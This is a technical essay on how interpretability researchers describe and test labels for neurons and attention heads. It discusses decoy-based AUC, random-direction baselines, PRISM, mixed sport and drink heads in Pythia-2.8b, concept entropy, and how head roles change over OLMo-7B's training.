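Simulation scoring is the usual way to test a description of a neuron, an individual unit of an MLP layer. A language model reads the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that it is unclear how reliably one model can predict another's activations. A low score could therefore reflect a bad prediction instead of a bad description.

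Another test checks whether the name separates the tokens that the head promotes from decoys. One common measure is the AUC (area under the curve):

AUC = pairs in which the category's token has the higher logit / all pairs of a category token and a decoy

A value of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is a perfect separation. Suppose a head labelled "months" gives these logits:

| Group | Tokens and logits |
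|---|---|
| Months | December 2.0, July 1.8, April 1.5 |
| Other words about time | Sunday 1.9, noon 1.6, breakfast 1.2 |
| Unrelated words | copper 0.2, table 0.1, the −0.3 |

The months have a higher logit than the unrelated decoys in all nine pairs, so the AUC is 1. When the decoys are other words about time, the months have the higher logit in only six of the nine pairs, and the AUC falls to 0.67. The choice of decoys would matter in the same way for the "months" head in Mistral-7B, which also seems to promote "Sunday" and "breakfast". Unrelated decoys can show that a name is roughly right, but closely related decoys are needed to show whether it is too narrow or too broad.

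A third option is to repeat the naming on lists from heads with random weights, or to shuffle the names between heads and score them again. If GPT-4o described a pattern for 40% of random heads, its 62% for trained heads would be much less impressive.

Elhelo and Geva relied on the human ratings to check GPT-4o's descriptions and used none of these tests. They did use random matrices, but only to set the threshold for predefined relations such as country to capital. They suggest asking a strong model to check each description against the mappings, or comparing several responses for the same head. The labels for Pythia-2.8b and the survey of GPT-2 Small's heads also depended on a researcher's reading of the evidence. The experiments that reversed country heads in Mistral-7B did use held-out questions and random heads. However, those experiments started with a category and then selected heads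 for it, so they tested the selection of heads, not a name inferred from a head's outputs.

Names would be easy to test on unseen tokens with MAPS, because the matrix M has a row for every token. GPT-4o described L16H11 in Pythia-6.9B as linking periods of time to related or longer ones. If "minutes" was not among the 30 salient tokens, a researcher could check whether its row promotes "hours". The researcher could score the description on twenty such predictions, then test the same predictions on other heads to see how specific the description is to L16H11.

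### Patterns in random directions

Whether a pattern is surprising depends on what it is compared with. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that converts each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A reader could find a clear name for the neuron from any one of these datasets, but the names would be unrelated. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four datasets.

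Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions in the vector space | 82% | 18% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 14% | 38% |

The neurons look highly meaningful when their top sentences are compared with random sentences. But random directions gave patterns just as often, so a consistent set of top sentences is not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

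Bolukbasi and colleagues offer several explanations. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The datasets also occupy different regions of the vector space, so the pattern changes from one dataset to another. Some annotators also see patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

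This study used sentence vectors, so its percentages don't apply to attention heads. The first explanation probably applies to them, because related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors. A random direction in the residual stream could easily have several sports or months among its top tokens. Comparing a head's list with random tokens is therefore too easy a test, and comparing it with the top tokens of random directions would be fairer. Lists calculated from weights need this comparison too, even though they don't depend on a text dataset.

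If a head's output raises the logits of ten sports, the head promotes those sports in that context, even if a random direction also produces a coherent list. The illusion comes from inferring that the head's role is sport just because those words belong together.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Some patterns in BERT held across datasets. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word that they tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's value rose. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, and for far fewer in all four.

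### Names based on inputs and outputs

Researchers usually name a neuron by the texts that activate it, but the words it promotes may suggest a different name. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active in sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the texts and the words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a name based on only one of them would not convey.

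One study compared three kinds of evidence for naming what a feature represents. It tested MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features, but not attention heads. The first method collects the texts that activate the feature most. The second projects the feature's direction onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does. The third sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most, so it includes effects through later layers, which the projection leaves out. GPT-4o mini then wrote a description from each kind of evidence, except where published descriptions already existed.

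For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. A description passed if the feature was more active on the first five. For the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model wrote short texts, then did the same for two random features. A judge model read the description and tried to pick which of the three sets of texts came from the described feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

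Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of them passed, compared with 71% of descriptions based on the vocabulary projection. Descriptions based on the projection did better on the output test. For features of Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the judge chose correctly for 57% of them, compared with 49% of those based on activating texts. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

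Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. Each pair described the same feature, once from activating texts and once from the projection. In 41 pairs the descriptions were similar. In 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the description from the projection was a broader version of the one from the texts. In the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear connection, even though each had passed both tests.

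Many labels for attention heads are based only on the words a head promotes and leave out what it attends to.

One could adapt the output test to heads by strengthening a head's output and asking a judge to match the resulting text to the head's label. Decoy texts from random heads would be easy to rule out, though. If the two decoys were about cookery and law, a judge could match "tennis" to a text about sport in general. The method also doesn't separate promoted tokens from suppressed ones, so a description could name words that the feature makes less likely.

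### Several names for one unit

A single description of a unit with several roles will be wrong or very vague. PRISM, Kopf and colleagues' method, produces five descriptions for each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature. It collects 1,000 passages from the 1% that activate the unit most and sorts them by meaning into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster using the 20 passages in it that activate the unit most.

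PRISM measures how similar the five descriptions are by converting them into vectors and averaging the cosine similarity of every pair. A high average suggests one role, and a low average suggests several. An earlier list had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but its descriptions were about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

To score a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fitted it, then calculated how well the unit's activation separated these from random texts. They also scored descriptions written from random sentences and descriptions taken from other neurons. These are the average AUCs for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

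| Source of the descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

An earlier method that writes only one description per neuron scored 0.64. PRISM scored 0.85, but that counts the best of five descriptions for each neuron. The best of five descriptions taken from other neurons scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's real descriptions, so the fair comparison is between 0.85 and 0.65. The improvement is still substantial. PRISM's best-of-five average was lower elsewhere, at 0.71 for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 0.57 and 0.54 for sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma.

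PRISM would need some changes to work on attention heads, because it ranks passages by a single number, the unit's activation, whereas a head writes a vector. Ranking passages by the length of that vector would favour whichever of the head's roles has the largest outputs. Clustering the output vectors would be more likely to separate a head's sports outputs from its closing-bracket outputs.

The similarity score could still be misleading. If the multiple-choice head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has a single copying role, five accurate descriptions of what it copies would look like evidence of several roles.

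## Heads that promote broad, mixed or overlapping categories

One of the heads that extract an athlete's sport in Pythia-2.8b also promotes beer, coffee and guns. Chughtai and colleagues labelled the head "hedonism, wealth, sport, violence". Several other heads in the model are just as hard to name, for different reasons.

### One wide category or several unrelated ones

The head with the four-part label is L21H9. Its 50 published tokens fall roughly into these groups:

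| Group | Tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 19 | beer, coffee, brewery, liquor |
| Guns and shooting | 10 | gun, firearm, bullets |
| Fighting and wrestling | 9 | fighters, wrestling, mma |
| Ball sports | 8 | tennis, soccer, golf |
| Other | 4 | stock, stocks, play, train |

Among these 50 tokens, only "stock" and "stocks" support "wealth", and "stock" can also mean part of a gun. The full list may contain better evidence further down.

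The source seems to determine which of several areas L21H9 promotes. When Chughtai and colleagues applied the head's OV circuit to Roger Federer, the only interpretable token above 1% was "tennis". David Beckham gave soccer and football, and the Colosseum gave "fight" and, less strongly, "boxing". A single leisure direction could explain the invented head's list of tennis, football and beer, which looks like L21H9's, but it explains L21H9 poorly because "beer" should then have appeared with "tennis".

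L22H15 has the label "communication, sports". Its top 50 tokens include "television", "broadcast" and "radio" as well as "football", "league" and "athletes". Televised sport connects the two groups, but two neighbouring categories fit the list better than a single one such as "media and entertainment", because a head for all entertainment should also promote words about films and music, and the list has none. Neither category explains "payment" or "storage", which are also on the list.

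On questions about sport, the broadcasting words drop out of L22H15's top tokens. The head's five strongest tokens for Michael Jordan, the baseball player Mike Trout and Tom Brady all concern sport or games, and the correct sport ranks first each time. The name "sports head" fits L22H15 on these prompts but is misleading elsewhere.

A head can also promote a single broad category. Chughtai and colleagues describe L17H30 as specialising in players and things that can be played. For all three athletes, its top tokens are "players", "player" and "play". The correct sport ranks much lower, at 35th for Jordan, 43rd for Trout and 29th for Brady. The head still helps with the question, raising the correct answer's logit by between 0.66 and 0.90.

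The strongest relation head on the Jordan prompt has a similar range. Its top two tokens are "games" and "roles", in that order, and its top 50 include "soccer", "violin" and "bass". People play all of these, so the verb "play" defines the category better than any subject area does. A reader looking for a topic such as sport or music could easily mistake this coherent category for a mixture.

### Categories narrower than their names

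L22H17, the basketball head, has the opposite problem, because its natural label would be too broad. It came up in the search for heads that extract an athlete's sport, which suggests calling it a "sports head". An average over athletes would not show the mistake. Suppose five of 15 athletes play basketball, and a head adds 3 to the correct sport's logit for those five and nothing for the other ten. Its average contribution is 1.0, the same as that of a head that adds 1.0 for every athlete.

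L26H8 may be another example. Its label is "places, culture, universities", but "ucla" is the only university among the 50 published tokens. Most of the places are in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Latin America, the Netherlands or the Philippines. The list also has parts of names, such as "los", "van" and "von". These are the head's strongest tokens on three country questions:

| Subject | Strongest tokens |
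|---|---|
| The Colosseum | Rome 1.21, Italy 1.07 |
| The Eiffel Tower | French 2.05, Paris 2.04 |
| The Taj Mahal | Paris 0.21, French 0.19 |

For the Taj Mahal, "India" ranks only about 22,600th among the tokens the head draws from the subject. A head for places in general should rank it higher. The label "places and names linked to Romance languages or Dutch" fits the published tokens more closely and would have predicted this failure. The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower fit both labels, so they can't distinguish between them, and the Taj Mahal prompt alone isn't enough to establish the narrower one.

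### Words with more than one meaning

Each token has one unembedding vector, whatever it means in context. A head that promotes "Golf" as a car therefore also promotes it as a sport. Chughtai and colleagues use this to explain why L18H25, which appears to specialise in transport and consumables, ranks eighth among the mixed heads on questions about sports and countries. They point out that a Golf is a car, swimming is a way of travelling and a track can belong to a railway.

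The head's output partly supports this explanation. For Mike Trout, its top three tokens are "Golf", "Track" and "golf". For Tom Brady, the top token is "Sport", which could conceivably come from sports cars. But "tennis", the third token that the head draws from the question about Michael Jordan, has no obvious link to transport. Unambiguous words would make a better test. The head should also promote other car models if it promotes "Golf" as a car, or cricket and rugby if it promotes "Golf" as a sport.

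L18H25 also contributes little to the correct answer. It adds 0.26 for Jordan, 0.06 for Trout and 0.17 for Brady, while L22H15 adds about 6 to 18 times as much. An imprecise label for L18H25 would therefore have little effect on an explanation of how the model answers these questions.

L13H31 is more important. It is a relation head for both sports and countries, labelled "location, positioning, places". Chughtai and colleagues conjecture that it promotes sports because a sport can be the first word of a place, as in "basketball stadium". They don't test this, and the explanation is too broad because it could apply to almost any noun. For example, "coffee" can begin "coffee shop" and "police" can begin "police station".

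Another possible explanation is that L13H31 marks the type of answer a question requires, like the heads in Llama that decode to the name of the task. Its top tokens include "languages", "professions", "roles" and "positions" as well as "cities" and "countries", which are all types of answer to factual questions. Its many place words could then reflect how many CounterFact questions are about locations. This is also a conjecture, but running the head on questions about professions and languages would test it. A head that marks the answer type should switch to "profession" or "language", whereas a location head should still favour places.

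The source word can also be ambiguous. L17H17, labelled "countries, ethnicities, politicians", produces "Jordan" and "Nile" when its OV circuit is applied to Michael Jordan. Copying his surname would explain "Jordan" but not "Nile", so the head seems to respond to "Jordan" as the name of a country. Someone who saw only the promoted words would count both as good evidence for a countries label, although neither describes the athlete.

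L21H9's top 50 tokens also include an ambiguous one, "atp". ATP is the name of both the men's tennis tour and a molecule that supplies cells with energy. For the physicist Niels Bohr, the head gives "energies", "ATP" and "energy", so the "atp" on its list could be evidence for sport or for something unrelated, depending on which prompt put it there.

### Facts that occur together

L17H2 promotes a country together with its cities and currency. These words nearly all belong to one place, which a broader label such as "geography" or "economics" would miss. A head for either of those categories would promote Rome and Berlin whatever the subject, whereas a head that extracts correlated facts should promote Paris and France for the Eiffel Tower, and Rome and Italy for the Colosseum. L17H2 mostly does the latter, although it also promotes "London" for the Eiffel Tower.

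Chughtai and colleagues found that similar heads handle France and Paris, and that the same is true of basketball and the NBA. They suggest that the model stores such features in superposition, representing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In experiments on small artificial networks, correlated features formed regular geometric patterns. Researchers don't yet know how a model computes with overlapping features without confusing them.

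Separating two words is difficult for a head if their unembedding vectors are similar, for example (1, 0.2) for France and (1, −0.2) for Paris. A head that writes (2, 0) adds 2.0 to both logits. To put France ahead by 1.0, it would have to write (2, 2.5), so the component that separates the two words must be larger than the component that promotes them both.

Other parts of the model can distinguish a country from its capital when a head does not. For the Eiffel Tower, L26H8 contributes slightly more to "Paris" than to "France", even though the answer should be a country. The model still answers "France" because the head's contribution is added to those of other components. The small difference in favour of "Paris" is not enough to label L26H8 a "capitals head".

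### Measuring how broad a head is

Ma and colleagues propose concept entropy as a measure of breadth. They apply it to heads in the last four layers of ViT-B/16, a CLIP image encoder, where TextSpan had given each head a list of descriptive phrases. A sentence-embedding model converts the phrases into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them by meaning into 12 groups, including location, text, animals and emotion. The researchers select colour, shape, texture, object and location from these groups as their core attributes.

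Each of a head's phrases then goes to the category whose centre is most similar to it. If p_j is the share of phrases in category j, the concept entropy is

H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

A head's entropy is 0 if all its phrases are about colour, and 2 bits, the maximum for four categories, if its phrases are evenly divided among four. Heads with low entropy are called "attribute heads", those with high entropy "generalization heads", and those in between "mixed heads". The definition gives no numerical cut-offs.

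The score depends on how finely someone divides the categories. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give

H = 0.36 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33 ≈ 1.36 bits

after rounding. Now split the largest category into two equal parts, such as warm colours and cool colours. The shares become 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy rises to 2.06 bits, although the head is unchanged. Splitting a category with share p into two halves always adds p bits. Dividing by the maximum possible entropy doesn't solve the problem, because the normalised score still rises from 0.68 to 0.89.

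The groups for L21H9 show the same effect in a real head. Wrestling and mixed martial arts are both fighting and sports, so they could fit with either the guns or the ball sports.

| Grouping of L21H9's tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Five groups, as in the first table | 2.15 bits |
| Guns and fighting combined as "violence" | 1.78 bits |
| Fighting and ball sports combined as "sport" | 1.82 bits |

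Concept entropy also ignores how closely the categories are related. A head whose phrases are half about colour and half about texture scores 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between colour and location. The first head might have a single broad role in describing surfaces, but it is harder to argue that the second has a single role. The measure is most useful for comparing heads under one fixed set of categories, and a comparison is more convincing if the heads' ranking stays roughly the same under a different set.

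Ma and colleagues used these classes of heads to control how CLIP learns a new task. They added trainable tokens for the five attributes and let each attribute head interact only with its own token. Generalization heads could not exchange information between the new tokens and the original ones, while mixed heads had no restrictions. The table shows average accuracy over 11 image datasets, on the image classes used in training and on new ones.

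| Treatment of the heads | Training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| All as generalization heads | 81.25% | 80.12% |
| All as mixed heads | 85.31% | 76.98% |
| According to their class | 85.94% | 79.73% |

Treating the groups of heads differently gave the best result on the training classes and nearly the best on new classes. This suggests that the grouping is useful, but it doesn't show that concept entropy put the right heads in each group. Randomly assigning heads to groups of the same sizes would test that.

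A head's breadth can be measured without named categories. Elhelo and Geva suggest looking at how skewed a head's saliency scores are across the vocabulary. A head that strongly transforms a few tokens and has little effect on the rest is specific in its inputs, while a head with similar scores for most tokens is more general. Splitting a category cannot change this result. But skewness measures the breadth of what a head acts on, not of what it promotes. A head that promotes the same ten sports whatever it attends to could look very general by this measure, even though its outputs are very narrow.

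### How many heads have several kinds of operation

Elhelo and Geva also counted heads with several kinds of operation. They sorted their 20 predefined relations into four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). A head belongs to a category if it implements or suppresses at least one of that category's relations. The table shows the share of heads that belong to more than one category, out of those that belong to at least one.

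| Model | Relations tested | Heads with several categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18 | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 18 | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 15 | 20% |
| Pythia-12B | 15 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 19 | 11% |

The number of relations tested varies because some relations had too few pairs of single-token words in a model's vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally falls as models get larger, and suggest that Llama-3.1 8B may be an exception because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. However, the share is the same for the two Pythia models and for the two Llama models, so the differences could also come from the training data, vocabulary or architecture.

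These categories are types of operation, not subjects. A head that maps countries to capitals and workers to workplaces counts as having one category, because both relations are "knowledge", but a head that maps countries to capitals and copies people's names counts as having two. The shares therefore don't measure how many heads combine sports with drinks or countries with politics.

The list of relations tested also limits how many heads appear to perform more than one operation. Suppose every head in a model performs exactly two operations, drawn at random from 100, and researchers test for 20 of the 100. They would find at least one operation in 36% of the heads and both in 4%. Only about 11% of the heads with a known operation would appear to have two, even though every head does. The real relations are not a random sample, so this doesn't estimate the true share in Llama, but it shows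 that a low count is weak evidence for single-purpose heads.

According to MAPS, the five heads in GPT-2 Small that copy or suppress names in the "Mary and John" task each also implement many other relations.

Several heads can also fit the same label. In the Llama-3.1 models, heads that share keys and values often implement the same or similar relations. If four heads in such a group all map countries to capitals, each is correctly labelled a capitals head, but calling one of them "the capitals head" wrongly implies that it is the only one.

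### Alternatives to a single name

A description can be longer than a name, and there are several ways to write one. The table applies five of them to L21H9.

| Approach | Description of L21H9 |
|---|---|
| Several weighted labels | drinks 38%, guns 20%, fighting 18%, ball sports 16% |
| Nested categories | recreation, including drinks and sport; sport, including tennis and wrestling |
| Label tied to an input | promotes an athlete's sport when the source is the athlete's name |
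| Source-to-target mappings | Federer → tennis; Beckham → soccer; Colosseum → fight |
| No label | L21H9 |

Weighted labels show that a head has more than one subject, but the weights depend on what the researcher counts. Six of the 19 drinks tokens are forms of the word "drink", so counting tokens exaggerates that group's share. Using SOMP to weight each group by the variance it explains would reduce this problem. Weighting by the share of prompts would show how often each subject appears in the dataset. A reader could not use any of these weights to predict what the head is likely to do on the next prompt.

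Nested categories work well when the only problem is the level of detail. L22H17 belongs under "basketball", and L22H15 belongs under the broader category "sport". A sensible rule is to choose the narrowest category that covers most of the words a head promotes. For L21H9, however, a category wide enough for coffee and firearms would include thousands of words that the head doesn't promote. "Golf" would also need a place under both sport and cars.

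A head's label can specify the inputs on which the head promotes a category. For example, L22H15 can be labelled a sports head on sports questions, even though it promotes television elsewhere. Researchers can test such a label on new prompts. However, a head with many roles needs a label with many conditions, and researchers will find only the conditions that their prompts cover.

The mappings that MAPS lists are the most precise of the five. The pair "Michael Jordan → Nile" shows a mistake in L17H17's output that readers couldn't see from the word "Nile" alone. But readers have to work out the general rule from a list of pairs. Such a list also describes L17H30 poorly, because that head produces "players" for every athlete and most of that output comes from the wording of the question.

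It is reasonable to leave a head unlabelled when its output is weak and miscellaneous, as with L18H25 on questions about sport. Ma and colleagues similarly give their mixed heads unrestricted access to the new tokens without deciding what each head represents. Researchers should still count unlabelled heads when they report results, because leaving them out would make the model look more orderly than it is.

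For most of the Pythia heads discussed here, the best compromise seems to be a label tied to an input, with a few example mappings. This handles mixed subjects and ambiguous words better than a list of topics, and it is short enough to be useful.

### Whether labels last through training

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracked how attention heads change during training, using all 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published many intermediate versions. The study used 40 versions from the first 838 billion tokens of training and the final version, which was trained on about 2.7 trillion. The test sentences stated 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa".

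For each token in a sentence, they used the information-flow method of Ferrando and Voita to find the heads that contributed to predicting it. They then gave each head a role based on where it contributed:

- A general head contributes to more than 10% of all tokens, averaged over the facts.
- An entity head passes the 10% threshold on the tokens of the subject and the answer.
- A relation-answer head passes it on the answers for a particular relation.
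- A fact-answer head passes it only on the answer to a particular fact.

A head that qualified for several roles was assigned the broadest one, and a head that qualified for none was counted as inactive. Between the first version and the last, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, and the share of them that were general heads fell from 83% to 55%, so the number of heads in more specialised roles grew faster.

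The table shows how often a head kept its role from one version to the next.

| Role | Kept the same role |
|---|---|
| General | 95% |
| Entity | 45% |
| Relation-answer | 72% |
| Fact-answer | 48% |
| Inactive | 96% |

By the next version, 29% of the fact-answer heads had become inactive and 21% had become relation-answer heads. Some of this instability may come from how the roles are defined. The general role depends on an average over every token of 160 sentences, while the fact-answer role can depend on a single answer of one or two tokens, so a small change in one contribution can move a head in or out of the fact-answer class. Hakimi and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the 10% threshold did not alter the overall trends, but the fact-answer role would still be noisier than the general role.

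They also compared each version's fact-answer heads with those of the final model. Even for the second-to-last version, the overlap was only 0.2, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set. Two sets of 99 heads with this overlap would have 33 in common. The second-to-last version had seen less than a third of the final model's training tokens, so the low overlap shows that many roles changed over a long period, not suddenly at the end of training.

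Many of the changes came after the model had learned to answer the questions. Its accuracy on location questions first reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens, but heads kept switching roles long afterwards. A head's old label may therefore no longer apply, even if the model's behaviour is stable.

The roles in this study describe how widely a head contributes, not which category of tokens it promotes. A head could promote countries throughout training and still change from a relation-answer head to a general head as it became active on more tokens. It could also keep the same role while switching from countries to sports. The small two-layer model gives more direct evidence that a head's vocabulary can change, because its prediction of "ago" moved from one head to another.

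Hakimi and colleagues could not apply their information-flow method to Pythia because Pythia computes attention and MLP contributions in parallel. But ranking a head's top tokens doesn't require that method, and Pythia also has published intermediate versions. Repeating the 10,000-prompt analysis on those versions would show whether L21H9 promoted sports, drinks and guns from the start or began promoting them one at a time.
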